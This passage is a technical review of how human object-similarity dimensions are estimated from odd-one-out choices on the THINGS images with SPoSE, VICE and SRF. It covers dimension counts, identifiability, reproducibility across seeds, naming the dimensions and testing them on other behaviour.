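4. Choose the number of dimensions with the lowest average error over 25 fits, then refit the model to the whole table.

Mahner and colleagues state that this keeps each training set below the size at which the hidden entries become predictable. Their theory does not establish this for the THINGS table, where 65% of the pairs is 1.1 million, about 17 times the 64,260 calculated above. That calculation assumes noise-free data and a convenient choice of pairs. More pairs may be needed if they are chosen at random, but the theory does not give the exact number. The case for the procedure therefore depends mainly on how well it works in simulations.

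### What the simulations show

Mahner and colleagues generated similarity tables from known dimensions and checked whether SRF could recover them. SRF recovered them accurately when each object belonged to a few dimensions, and less accurately when most objects had some weight on most dimensions. Adding noise reduced accuracy only modestly. SRF also handled missing entries better than two standard ways of filling them in, even at most levels of missing data where there were fewer observed similarities than weights to estimate. Filling in the gaps before running SRF made its results worse.

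On simulated tables, SRF's procedure came closer to the true number of dimensions than two older methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. The scree test finds the point where further directions of variation stop getting much weaker, and parallel analysis keeps the directions that are stronger than those in random data. The comparison did not include ordinary cross-validation, so it does not measure how much the leakage problem matters in practice. The simulated tables were generated from non-negative dimensions and dot products, which is the structure that SRF assumes.

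Fitting the wrong number of dimensions may do limited harm. Mahner and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest relative error this can cause in the weights, [1 − (r/r*)^¼]², where r is the number fitted and r* is the true number. If the true number were 35 and we fitted 66, the error would be at least 3%. Because this minimum grows slowly, they infer that SRF tolerates small mistakes, but the actual error could be much larger.

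Another set of simulations compared SRF with RSA as tests for a particular property. The similarity tables were built from four unrelated properties with added noise, and each property was tested in turn. RSA compared the property with the whole noisy table, while SRF first split the table into dimensions and tested the property against the one that matched it best. For each object, the dimensions were matched using only the other objects, so that the matching would not inflate the result.

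SRF detected the properties at considerably higher noise levels than RSA. Its advantage grew when the tables came from real SPoSE dimensions, drawn five at a time with 50 objects. RSA often missed dimensions that contribute little to overall similarity, such as "fluffy/soft" or "orange", while SRF detected both these and broad ones, such as "food-related", at high rates. However, SRF received the true number of dimensions in these tests. Researchers would have to estimate that number with real data, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

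### Five counts for human choices

Researchers have now published at least five different numbers of dimensions for human choices about the THINGS objects.

| Dimensions | Method | Choices collected | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | SPoSE | 1.45 million | Penalty and cut-off |
| 45 | VICE | About 1.5 million | Prior and pruning rule |
| 66 | SPoSE | 4.7 million | Penalty and cut-off |
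| 68 | VICE | 4.7 million | Prior and pruning rule |
| 35 | SRF | 4.7 million | Error on held-out pairs |

The 49-dimensional embedding comes from Zheng and colleagues, and the 45-dimensional one from the representative VICE fit. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (2024), Contier, Baker and Hebart used the 66-dimensional embedding to study brain activity. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues obtained the 68-dimensional embedding to compare people with neural networks.

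Both SPoSE and VICE found about 20 more dimensions with the larger collection. For VICE, we would expect an increase even if people's judgments stayed the same, because more choices make the weights more certain. A weight with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 fails the 95% test. With about three times as many choices, the standard deviation would fall to roughly 0.11 and the same weight would pass at 96%. Dimensions that previously had too few objects with passing weights can then survive the pruning. For SPoSE, the changes to the penalty and the cut-off may also have contributed.

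The 35 dimensions come from the same large collection as the 66, so data size does not explain the lower number. The main difference is the rule for choosing the number. SPoSE keeps a dimension if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty, while SRF adds dimensions only as long as the error on held-out pairs falls. The similarities measured for those pairs are noisy. If people keep a pair together a third of the time, its measured rate over eight trials will typically be off by about 0.17. A dimension that changes the similarity of a few pairs by a few hundredths would hardly affect the error, so SRF may leave it out even if it is real.

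The number of dimensions also varies within a single method, though by less. Zheng and colleagues got between 47 and 50 dimensions when they repeated their SPoSE fit with 11 other random seeds. Muttenthaler and colleagues averaged 52 with SPoSE on essentially the same data, but they used a different penalty, more initial dimensions and a longer fit. A difference of three or four dimensions between two studies can therefore result from the seed and fitting choices alone, without any psychological difference.

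Predictive accuracy gives little reason to prefer one number of dimensions over another. Test sets and noise ceilings differ slightly between studies, so the fairest comparison is the share of the gap between chance and the noise ceiling that each embedding closes. This share is 89% for SPoSE with 49 dimensions and SRF with 35, and 90% for VICE with 45 and SPoSE with 66. On the large collection, SRF's accuracy was 63.97% and SPoSE's was 64.12%, so SPoSE's 31 additional dimensions yielded about 15 more correct predictions in every 10,000. SRF also matched SPoSE's original correlation of 0.90 with the measured similarities of the 48 test objects.

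The additional dimensions may still capture finer distinctions within a category, which random triplets rarely test. The 66 dimensions may be the better choice for a study of how people tell one bird from another, while the 35 give a more compact summary of the broad structure.

### What "the number of human dimensions" can mean

Each count is the number of dimensions that could be justified with a particular method, amount of data and set of pictures. Different pictures give different numbers. *Core dimensions of human material perception* collected 1.8 million choices about 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions. SRF found 10 dimensions in similarity ratings of 120 animal pictures but only 6 in ratings of 120 pictures from various categories. A more varied set can yield fewer dimensions, presumably because large differences between categories dominate the ratings and hide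 finer differences.

The evidence supports the claim that between 35 and 68 non-negative dimensions are enough to predict most of what is predictable in people's choices about random triplets of these objects. Three methods with different assumptions agree on that range. Claiming that the human mind has 49 or 66 dimensions for objects would go well beyond this evidence. So would claiming that a neural network has a richer representation than people because its embedding has more dimensions, unless both embeddings came from the same objects, the same method and a similar number of equally noisy choices.

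## Checking that the dimensions are not an accident of the fit

Two embeddings can have the same number of dimensions and predict the same choices, yet describe the objects differently. A model is identifiable if the data determine a unique set of parameter values. For an embedding, this means a unique table of weights, apart from the order of the columns, which has no meaning. We can work out when this holds for perfect data, but for real data, researchers refit the model from different seeds (random starting points) and check whether the same dimensions reappear.

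### How far an embedding can turn

The embedding of the dog, the cow and the car kept its similarities when turned by 45 degrees. The same holds for any table of weights W and any rotation Q, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing and QQᵀ drops out of the product:

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Fu, Huang and colleagues explain in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) that constraints such as non-negativity can make a solution unique by ruling out most choices of Q. How many choices these constraints rule out depends on the objects.

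Suppose object A has weights of 1 and 0.5 on two dimensions, and object B has 0.5 and 1. Neither object has a zero weight, so we can rotate the embedding by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction before a weight goes negative.

| Embedding | A | B | Similarity of A and B | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 3.00 |
| Turned 26.6° one way | (0.67, 0.89) | (0, 1.12) | 1 | 2.68 |
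| Turned 26.6° the other way | (1.12, 0) | (0.89, 0.67) | 1 | 2.68 |

The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is 3 × cos(angle) here. It is highest for the original embedding and falls as the angle changes in either direction, so it pushes the fit to one of the two edges. Both edges have the same penalty and the same similarities, so neither the data nor the penalty determines which object is the mixed one. If the dimensions are "red" and "food", A is a red food and B is only a food at one edge, while A is only red and B is a red food at the other.

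A third object with weights of 1 and 0 rules out one of the two directions of rotation, because any turn that way gives it a negative weight. The fit can now settle either at the original embedding, where the weights of the three objects sum to 4.00, or at a turn of 26.6 degrees the other way, where they sum to 4.02. Between these two solutions, the sum rises to 4.12. A fit that starts beyond this peak can settle at the 26.6-degree solution even though it is slightly worse, which is one way that different seeds lead to different dimensions.

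### What the choices leave open

Odd-one-out choices leave more than the angle of the axes undetermined. Adding the same amount to all three similarities changes no prediction, so the choices can't reveal a property that all objects share equally. For the same reason, an embedding whose dimensions mix several properties can predict exactly the same choices as one whose dimensions each capture a single property.

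Suppose a set contains only animals, with weights of (1, 0), and tools, with weights of (0, 1). Two animals have a similarity of 1, and an animal and a tool have a similarity of 0. If we change the weights to (1.37, 0.37) for animals and (0.37, 1.37) for tools, these similarities rise to 2 and 1. Both rise by 1, so the predictions stay the same, but every animal now has some weight on the tool dimension. SPoSE avoids the second set of weights because they sum to 1.73 per object instead of 1. SRF has to reproduce the baseline similarity between unrelated objects, which pushes it towards mixed weights like these.

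The choices also provide no information about how similar an object is to itself, because no triplet contains the same object twice. Rotation keeps A's similarity to itself at 1.25, but the choices do not require that value. If A and B both had weights of (1, 0), their similarity would still be 1 but their weights would sum to only 2, so for this pair alone, the penalty would favour giving them identical weights.

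Other objects limit this freedom. In the one-dimensional example with the lobster, the dog and the cow, the three pairwise similarities (2, 3 and 6) fix the lobster's similarity to itself at 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. More dimensions require more objects, and noise makes the calculation less exact. In their work on SRF, Mahner and colleagues assume that the self-similarities are known, and in a table scaled from 0 to 1 each equals 1. This assumption is reasonable for similarities computed from a network's activity, but odd-one-out choices don't measure an object's similarity to itself.

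### When non-negative dimensions are unique

If the similarities are measured perfectly and the embedding W has no more dimensions than are needed to reproduce them, every alternative embedding has the form WQ, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The embedding is unique, apart from the order of its columns, if every Q that does more than reorder the columns makes at least one weight negative.

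The simplest guarantee is separability, which requires each dimension to have at least one pure object, with weight on that dimension alone. Applying Q turns a pure object's weights into a positive multiple of one row of Q. The new weights must also be non-negative, so no row of Q can contain a negative number. The rows of Q are also at right angles to each other. Non-negative rows can be at right angles only if no two of them have a positive number in the same column, so Q can only reorder the dimensions.

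*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes this assumption as rather strong and notes that most data sets do not satisfy it. The THINGS embedding doesn't satisfy it either. In the 49-dimensional version, each of the 1,854 objects has at least three non-zero weights, so none is pure.

A weaker requirement is the sufficiently scattered condition. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives it in two parts, for r dimensions:

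1. Take any list of r non-negative weights whose sum is at least √(r − 1) times its length (the square root of the sum of squares). It must be possible to build this list by adding up positive multiples of the objects' own weights.
2. Apart from reordering, no rotation or reflection keeps all the objects' weights non-negative.

The theorem covers the general case, in which the data are the product of two different tables, and it requires both tables to meet the condition. In a symmetric factorisation the two tables are the same, so only W has to meet it. The second part of the condition then restates uniqueness. The first part requires the objects to spread widely enough to surround all the fairly even mixtures of the dimensions.

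A case with three dimensions shows what "widely" means. One possible rotation replaces each weight with two-thirds of the object's total minus that weight.

| Original weights | Share on the strongest dimension | Weights after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 60% | (0.33, 1.33, 3.33) |
| (3, 1, 0) | 75% | (−0.33, 1.67, 2.67) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 100% | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

Suppose there are six objects, one for each ordering of the weights 3, 2 and 0 across three dimensions. Each dimension has two objects with zero weight, but the rotated embedding is also non-negative, with the same similarities and L1 penalty. The rotated embedding gives each object its largest weight on the dimension where it previously had none. If the weights are 3, 1 and 0 instead, the six objects satisfy the condition and the embedding is unique, even though none of the objects is pure.

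*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) notes that with only two dimensions, the condition is no weaker than separability. That explains the first example, where neither A nor B is pure.

Uniqueness also fails whenever one property occurs only together with another. For example, every bird is an animal, so a dog might have weights of (1, 0) on "animal" and "bird", and a robin (1, 1). A rotation of 45 degrees gives the dog (0.71, 0.71) and the robin (0, 1.41). The similarities are unchanged, but the first dimension now means "animal other than a bird". An object with weight on "bird" and none on "animal" would rule out this rotation, but no such object exists. Which version has the lower L1 penalty then depends on the mix of objects. With one dog for each robin, the rotated version has the lower sum of weights (2.83 against 3), but with two dogs for each robin, the original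 does (4 against 4.24).

There is reason to expect the THINGS embedding to be nearly unique, because it is sparse and covers many objects. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) observes that sparse tables typically meet the scattering condition, while dense ones often do not. According to *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020), a table with more rows is more likely to meet the condition if the rows are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. But the theorem assumes noise-free similarities and the correct number of dimensions, and studies of human choices have neither.

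### Matching dimensions across seeds

The practical test is to fit the model again and look for the same dimensions. Zheng and colleagues compared their 11 further SPoSE fits, which had 47 to 50 dimensions each. On average, they could pair 38.75 dimensions between any two fits at a correlation of 0.8 or higher, so about ten dimensions in each fit, or one in five, had no close counterpart in the other.

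A correlation of 0.8 is also a fairly loose match. If a dimension rotates towards an unrelated dimension whose weights have the same variance, the correlation between its original and rotated versions is the cosine of the angle. A correlation of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a rotation of 37 degrees, which is larger than the 26.6-degree rotation that changed the description of A and B.

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a similar test on VICE and SPoSE with 20 seeds each. For every dimension, they found the most similar dimension in each of the other 19 fits and averaged the 19 correlations. They counted a dimension as reproducible if the average was above 0.8. The last two columns below convert their percentages into approximate numbers of dimensions.

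| Items | VICE, reproducible | SPoSE, reproducible | VICE, not reproducible | SPoSE, not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 87.0% | 81.3% | 6 of 44 | 10 of 52 |
| 2,372 adjectives | 76.8% | 71.6% | 5 of 21 | 6 of 22 |
| 36 foods | 87.4% | 62.9% | Fewer than 1 of 5 | 6 of 16 |

The advantage of VICE is statistically significant for objects and foods but not for adjectives. VICE has this advantage because it finds fewer unstable dimensions, not because it finds a larger number of stable ones. For the THINGS objects, SPoSE found about 42 reproducible dimensions and VICE about 38. VICE is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants every dimension to be dependable. To get as many dependable dimensions as possible, a researcher could use SPoSE and discard those that do not reappear.

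This way of matching can overstate stability, because two dimensions in one fit may both match the same dimension in another. If one seed gives a single "animal" dimension and another gives two overlapping versions of it, all three may count as reproducible. Mahner and colleagues avoid this in SRF with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the dimensions of two fits one to one to maximize the total similarity of the pairs.

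### Split-half reliability over objects

Searching for the best match creates another bias, because the best of 68 candidates will correlate somewhat with a given dimension by luck alone. To deal with this in their comparison of people with neural networks, Mahner and colleagues split the objects into odd- and even-numbered halves. They fitted VICE from 32 seeds and used the odd objects to find each dimension's best match in the other fits. They then measured the correlation between the matched dimensions on the even objects, which they had not used for matching.

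For SRF, Mahner and colleagues used 30 seeds and 100 random splits of the objects. They applied the test to several kinds of data, including brain recordings and the output of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

| Data | Items | Dimensions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity ratings of animal pictures | 120 | 10 | Above 0.99 |
| Human odd-one-out choices (THINGS) | 1,854 | 35 | 0.96 |
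| CLIP's responses to THINGS images | 1,854 | 40 | 0.94 |
| Human word associations | 8,647 | 268 | 0.94 |
| Recordings from macaque visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 0.91 |
| Brain scans of one person viewing scenes | 9,841 | 78 | 0.82 |

These values include the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), which raises a measured correlation r. Without it, the 0.96 for human choices would be about 0.92, and the 0.82 for brain scans about 0.69. Psychologists developed the correction for tests split into two halves, because each half gives a noisier score than the whole test. It is less clear why it should apply here, since two fits that correlate at 0.92 on half of the objects should correlate at about 0.92 on all of them. The uncorrected values are probably the better guide.

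Averages can also hide unstable dimensions. With 35 dimensions, a mean reliability of 0.92 could result from 32 that reappear perfectly and three that hardly reappear at all. Anyone interpreting a particular dimension needs to know how reliable it is.

### Choosing one run

Researchers usually need a single embedding, but averaging the runs is not a reliable way to get one, because an average of several solutions need not be a solution itself. If we average the two edge solutions from the first example, A becomes (0.89, 0.45) and B becomes (0.45, 0.89). Their similarity is then 0.8, although it was exactly 1 in both solutions. Mahner and colleagues say they report one actual run of SRF because averaging can cause this kind of distortion.

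Studies choose that run in different ways. Those using SRF take the most central run (the one most like the others). The earlier comparison of people and networks used the VICE run whose dimensions had the highest average reliability. Muttenthaler and colleagues took the run with the median error on held-out choices. Such a run predicts about as well as usual, but its dimensions could still be unusual. Choosing the most reliable run makes unusual dimensions less likely, though its reliability will be higher than a typical run's.

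### Stable blends and convincing extras

A dimension can appear in the fit from every random seed and still combine several properties. SPoSE's L1 penalty favours merging similar dimensions whatever the starting point, so every fit may produce the same merged dimension. Zheng and colleagues list better reproducibility among the benefits of merging.

Inspecting the top objects may not reveal a blend either. When a dimension merges "plant" and "green", leaves rank far above green cars and bottles, so the top objects seem to reflect a single concept. Mahner and colleagues asked two raters whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable, and the raters agreed 90% of the time. Raters can notice a blend when half the top objects are tools and half are fruit, but they are less likely to notice one when every top object has both of the blended properties.

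A fit with one dimension too many can mislead in a different way, by splitting a real dimension in two. A weight of 1 on "animal" can become 0.8 on one dimension and 0.6 on another without changing any similarity, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. SRF has no penalty to discourage this.

The spare dimension can then fit noise. If people happened to pair the otter with the toad unusually often, both can gain weight on the second "animal" dimension. That dimension's top objects are still all animals, so someone inspecting them could easily find a name for it, perhaps "wetland animals". Mahner and colleagues see this danger in fitting too many dimensions. It is a separate problem from giving a real dimension the wrong name.

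Refitting from new seeds may not expose a dimension that comes from chance pairings, such as those of the otter and the toad, because every seed uses the same choices. Splitting the objects into halves doesn't help, because both halves come from the same fits. A stricter test would split the choices, fit each half separately and match the resulting dimensions. The large THINGS collection would allow this, since each half would contain about 2.35 million choices, more than the whole collection used to find the original 49 dimensions.

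## Naming the dimensions, and what the human ones are

The fitting method produces each dimension as a column of 1,854 weights, one per object, without a name. To name a dimension, researchers sort the objects by weight, show people the photographs near the top and ask what they have in common. The name is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even when the dimension reappears with every random seed.

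### How a column of numbers gets a name

Mahner and colleagues followed this procedure for 70 dimensions of VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Twelve people aged 25 to 35 looked at 30 images for each dimension in the laboratory, arranged in five rows of six. The top row held the images with the highest weights. The rows below held images from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles, counting down from the top. Each person gave up to five labels for each dimension.

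The lower rows help people choose between names that all fit the top row. If the top row shows six dogs, "dog", "pet", "furry" and "animal" all fit. A lizard and a beetle further down would leave only "animal". The network's embedding covered 24,102 images, so the last row came from around the 7,700th image. People saw no images below that, which is reasonable if the dimension is sparse and most of the remaining weights are near zero.

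Mahner and colleagues counted how often each label occurred and showed the six most frequent for each dimension. A plain count treats "round" and "circular" as different answers, so a property with many synonyms can rank lower than one with a single obvious word. Computer crashes also left three of the twelve data sets incomplete (32%, 80% and 93%), so some dimensions had fewer labellers than others. For a comparison of 162 vision networks, researchers used an online crowd instead.

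Mahner and colleagues labeled their 68 human dimensions by matching each one to the most similar dimension in an earlier SPoSE embedding and reusing its label, without allowing repeats. They cite the 2020 embedding as the source, but its 49 labels could not cover 68 dimensions without repeats. They also write that the earlier dimensions came from the same choice data as their own, which fits the 66-dimensional embedding better. In either case, the accuracy of a reused label depends on how closely the two dimensions match.

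### Agreement on names, and a test without words

In *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber reports that participants in the 2020 study labelled most of the 49 dimensions easily and very consistently, with names such as "food-related" and "red". A name that participants agree on is more than one researcher's impression, but it can still be wrong because they all look at the same photographs. If the images that score highest on a dimension all happen to show red fruit, people may agree on "fruit" when the dimension is about red.

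The two experts in Mahner's laboratory agreed 90% of the time on whether a dimension reflected a single concept. Their task was easier because they did not have to agree on which concept it was. They could also have agreed often by chance. If each expert had picked "one concept" for a random 90% of the dimensions, they would have agreed about 82% of the time. The experts did not know whether a dimension came from people or a network, so their expectations about either could not easily influence the ratings.

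In a different kind of test in 2020, Hebart and colleagues showed participants example images from the high and low ends of a dimension, without its name, and had them rate individual objects along it. As Riesenhuber describes, these ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of the objects.

If participants had seen no pattern in the examples, their ratings would have been mostly noise and could not have predicted similarity. The result is good evidence that people can perceive the dimensions as a set. It is weaker evidence about any single dimension, because a prediction from 49 ratings can stay accurate when people misread a few of the dimensions. It also doesn't test the names, since participants could rate an object correctly without knowing a word for the property.

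### The list of human dimensions

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a label for each of the 66 dimensions from 2023. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text.) The table below sorts these labels into seven groups and leaves out the ending "-related". Labels that fit two groups are under the one that matches their first word.

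| Group | Number | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Living things, body, food and drink | 8 | animal; plant; body or people; body part; head; food; dessert; fluid or drink |
| Function, activity and setting | 22 | transportation or movement; tools or elongated; electronics or technology; house or furnishing; household; bathroom or wetness; seating, standing or lying; box or container; construction or craftsman; farm or historical; medicine; measurement or numbers; weapon or danger; music, hearing or hobby; sports or playing; foot or walking; seeing, small or round; flying or sky; water; outdoors; heat or light; coldness or winter |
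| Value and social meaning | 5 | valuable or precious; disgusting or slimy; child or cute; feminine (stereotypical); masculine (stereotypical) |
| Material and texture | 6 | metallic or artificial; wood or brown; textile; paper or flat; fluffy or soft; decay or grainy |
| Colour | 8 | red; orange; yellow; green; white; black; sand-coloured; colourful or playful |
| Shape | 11 | circular or round; spherical or voluminous; elliptical or curved; tubular; stick-shaped or cylindrical; cylindrical, conical or cushioning; long or thin; thin or flat; pointed or spiky; string or stringy; upright, elongated or voluminous |
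| Pattern | 6 | repetitive or spiky; grid or grating; beams or mesh; oriented or many things; coarse pattern or many things; fine-grained pattern |

The 49 dimensions from 2020 capture many of the same properties as the 66. The examples that Riesenhuber and MPI CBS mention include food, animals, transportation, technology, the head or face, "valuable", "fluffy" and "red", which all have close counterparts among the 66.

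The number of dimensions in a group is a poor guide to the group's importance. Food has one broad dimension and colour has eight, but the food dimension contributes far more to overall similarity than "orange" does. The list also depends on the photographs. No label mentions blue, for example, perhaps because few of the objects are blue or because the blue ones already share another dimension, such as "water-related".

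Several names are also so similar that readers could not reliably tell from the names alone which dimension an object belongs to. The list has both "household" and "house-related or furnishing-related", and "many things" and "spiky" each appear in two labels. Researchers who depend on these distinctions need the weights or at least the example images.

### Describing one object by its weights

The typical object has weight on 14 dimensions in the fit by Zheng and colleagues. But according to Riesenhuber, keeping only six to eleven dimensions per object, chosen separately for each object, was enough to preserve 95–99% of the model's performance.

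The koala, doormat and pretzel from the MPI CBS press release illustrate how to read such a description, here with real dimensions but invented weights.

| Dimension | Koala | Doormat | Pretzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-related | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Child-related or cute | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluffy or soft | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Thin or flat | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sand-coloured | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Food-related | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

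The koala's column describes an animal that is fairly fluffy and somewhat cute. Its similarity to the doormat is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, all from "fluffy or soft". The doormat and the pretzel have a similarity of 0.66, from flatness and colour. The koala and the pretzel have no dimensions in common, so their similarity is 0. The model therefore predicts that 40% of people will leave out the koala, 39% the pretzel and 21% the doormat.

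The koala's largest weight has no effect on this prediction, because neither of the other objects is an animal. Someone who picks the koala as the odd one out might explain that it is the only living thing, but the model can only represent that choice through properties that the doormat and the pretzel share. A list of an object's largest weights therefore describes the object well but may not explain a particular choice.

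### Labels that name two properties

Of the 66 labels, 44 contain the word "or". Many of these join near-synonyms, as in "circular or round". Others join different properties, such as "wood-related or brown", "tools or elongated" and "paper-related or flat". These properties tend to occur together in the photographs, since most wooden objects are brown and many tools are long. The label "wood-related or brown" leaves it unclear whether people grouped the objects by material, colour or both.

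Objects that are only wooden or only brown can help to show which property the dimension represents. A white-painted wooden chair should have a high weight if the dimension is about wood and a low one if it is about brown, while a bar of chocolate should show the reverse. If the chair had a weight of 0.9, the chocolate 0.4 and a brown wooden desk 1.3, the dimension would look like a sum of the two properties, with wood counting for more. Researchers could check objects already in the set without collecting new data, but for new photographs they would need more odd-one-out choices or direct ratings.

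Another approach is to use nouns instead of photographs. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports 50 dimensions from choices about 1,388 nouns. Words and pictures shared many semantic dimensions, but the words yielded only a few visual ones, which concerned shape and not colour or texture. People know that lemons are yellow but seem to make little use of this when they only read the word.

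A colour dimension therefore seems to depend on seeing the colour. If choices about nouns produced a dimension like "wood-related or brown", "wood" would be the better name for it. The similarities from words and pictures correlated at 0.83, so losing colour and texture changed the overall pattern of similarity only moderately.

### Labels that depend on culture

The list includes "feminine (stereotypical)" and "masculine (stereotypical)". Such dimensions can arise when participants keep together objects that their culture associates with women or with men, such as a lipstick and a handbag. The word "stereotypical" shows that the label describes this association, not a property of the objects.

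Culture can affect both the odd-one-out choices and the names. People from another country might give the same images a different name, which would leave the weights unchanged. But if they made the odd-one-out choices too, the dimension itself might change or disappear. Researchers would need to collect new choices, not just new labels, to tell these cases apart. The same concern applies to "disgusting or slimy" and "valuable or precious", since people in different places disagree about which foods are disgusting and which objects are precious.

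This matters more when researchers use the dimensions to train a model. E and colleagues fine-tuned multimodal models on explanations based on the 66 dimensions to make the models' choices more like people's. They warn that the gender dimensions show how such data can carry social norms and biases that people may not want to pass on to a model wholesale.

### Objects with middling weights

People name a dimension mainly from its top images, but most of its influence can come from other objects. Suppose 20 objects have a weight of 2 on a dimension and another 400 have a weight of 0.6. The dimension adds 4 (2 × 2) to the similarity of each pair of top objects, and only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) to each pair of lower-weight objects. But there are 190 top pairs and 79,800 lower-weight pairs, so the lower-weight pairs account for about 73% of the similarity the dimension adds and the top pairs for about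 2%, with mixed pairs making up the rest. A name that fits the top 20 objects may therefore not describe what the other 400 share.

Mahner and colleagues tested the names of their network dimensions in several ways. They first built a formula that predicts an image's weights from the network's response to it, so that they could obtain weights for new images. The formula was accurate, explaining at least 75% of the variation in every dimension and more than 85% in most. They then ran three tests:

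- They made heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affected its weight on a dimension. The highlighted parts fitted the names.
- They used an image generator to create pictures with the highest possible weight on a dimension. They sampled 100,000 pictures, took the best ones and adjusted them to raise the weight further. These pictures also appeared to match the names.
- They changed the colour, shape or background of existing images. The weights largely rose and fell as the names predicted.

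A direct comparison with the human dimensions revealed problems with the names, even though the earlier results had seemed to support them. The top images for the network's animal-related dimension closely resembled those for the human one, but some animals had very low weights on the network's dimension, while cages, mesh and various natural objects had high weights. The network's string-related dimension also included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

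The heatmaps and generated pictures probably missed this because they mostly show what a high weight looks like, and generated pictures are extreme examples by design. The comparison with human dimensions worked because it turned up objects that fit the name but have a low weight, or that have a high weight but don't fit the name. Researchers can look for such counterexamples without a second embedding. To test the name "animal", they could ask people to rate how much of an animal each object is and compare the ratings with the weights, focusing on the largest disagreements.

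A wrong name can mislead later research. MPI CBS suggests that some patients with brain damage who cannot identify certain animals may have trouble recognising the property "fluffy", which might lead to other forms of therapy. But the label in the 2023 list is "fluffy or soft", which covers both appearance and feel. A cactus with white hairs looks fluffy but is not soft. Researchers would need to know which of these the dimension reflects before testing patients for such a deficit.

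### Language models and dimension names

A language model could propose names from the same image grids, which would let researchers label thousands of dimensions with little effort. Its names would need the same checks, because a model given only the top images has no more information than a person looking at them.

E and colleagues gave language models the related task of explaining choices using dimension names that people had already assigned. For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time from the human embedding and found the one whose removal most changed the predicted probability of the human choice. They gave that dimension's name to Qwen2.5-72B, which explained how it applied to the three objects. Another model, Kimi-K3, then judged a random sample of the explanations.

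| Kimi-K3's judgment of the explanation | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the given dimension | 93% | 96% |
| Makes only correct claims about the objects | 73% | 81% |
| Logically supports the choice | 70% | 70% |
| Connects the dimension to the objects without forcing it | 55% | 62% |

Kimi-K3 judged that about four in ten of each writer's explanations forced the connection. The names may be part of the reason, if they describe the highest-scoring objects better than middling ones. But the procedure also uses only one dimension per choice, when several may have mattered, and both the writer and the judge can make mistakes. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how many names are wrong.

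One of the published explanations suggests that the name "food-related" may not fully describe its dimension. The three objects are a corset, some bacon and a piggy bank, with the corset as the odd one out and food as the relevant dimension. Removing a dimension can change the prediction only if at least two of the three objects have weight on it, so the piggy bank or the corset must have some weight on the food dimension. Yet the language model wrote that neither has a significant connection to food. The piggy bank is more likely to have that weight, perhaps because it looks like a pig, but readers would not expect this from the name.

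## Testing the human dimensions on other behaviour and other kinds of image

A dimension can reappear with every seed and have a fitting name, yet matter only when people pick the odd one out. Contier and colleagues argue that this task draws on the minimal information needed to tell objects apart, which people also use to categorise objects, generalise from them and talk about them. Researchers have tested this by using the weights to predict behaviour in other tasks. They have also applied the method to materials, scenes and actions to see which dimensions reappear.

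### Categories, typicality and listed properties

Zheng and colleagues tested their 49 dimensions on three kinds of data that they had not used to fit them. They began with 318 objects from 23 categories that Battig and Montague published in 1969. For each object, they found the other object with the most similar weights and predicted that the two belonged to the same category. The prediction was right for 84.6% of the objects, compared with about 4% for picking a category at random.

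Typicality is how good an example of its category an object is. For instance, a robin is a more typical bird than a chicken. To predict typicality, Zheng and colleagues averaged the weights of all the objects in a category and took the dot product of each object's weights with this average. Suppose the average fruit has weights of 1.2 on "food" and 0.4 on "plant". An apple with weights of 1.4 and 0.5 gets 1.88, and a coconut with 0.9 and 0.4 gets 1.24, so the model predicts that the apple is more typical. They correlated these values with published norms for the nine categories that had at least 25 objects.

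| Category | Correlation with typicality norms |
|---|---|
| Weapon | 0.69 |
| Vehicle | 0.67 |
| Clothing | 0.66 |
| Vegetable | 0.62 |
| Fruit | 0.55 |
| Furniture | 0.43 |
| Body part | 0.42 |
| Tool | 0.34 |
| Animal | −0.14 |

Only the first five correlations are statistically significant. The lack of a significant correlation for animals is surprising, since "animal" is one of the clearest dimensions in the embedding. The norms may partly explain it, because some of them record how often people name an object when asked for examples of a category. People may think first of familiar animals, such as dogs, while the dot product is highest for animals that share the most with other animals.

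The last test used the properties that people had listed for objects in the collection by Devereux and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 100 most common properties to predict it from an object's weights, using 413 objects. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random object with the property above a random object without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the median for SPoSE was 0.897.

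### What the tie with word vectors implies

Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on the word vectors that they had used to predict odd-one-out choices.

| Test | SPoSE (49) | Sense vectors (50) | Sense vectors (300) | Murphy vectors (50) | Murphy vectors (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, share correct | 0.846 | 0.713 | 0.846 | 0.336 | 0.786 |
| Typicality, median correlation | 0.545 | 0.418 | 0.520 | −0.254 | 0.555 |
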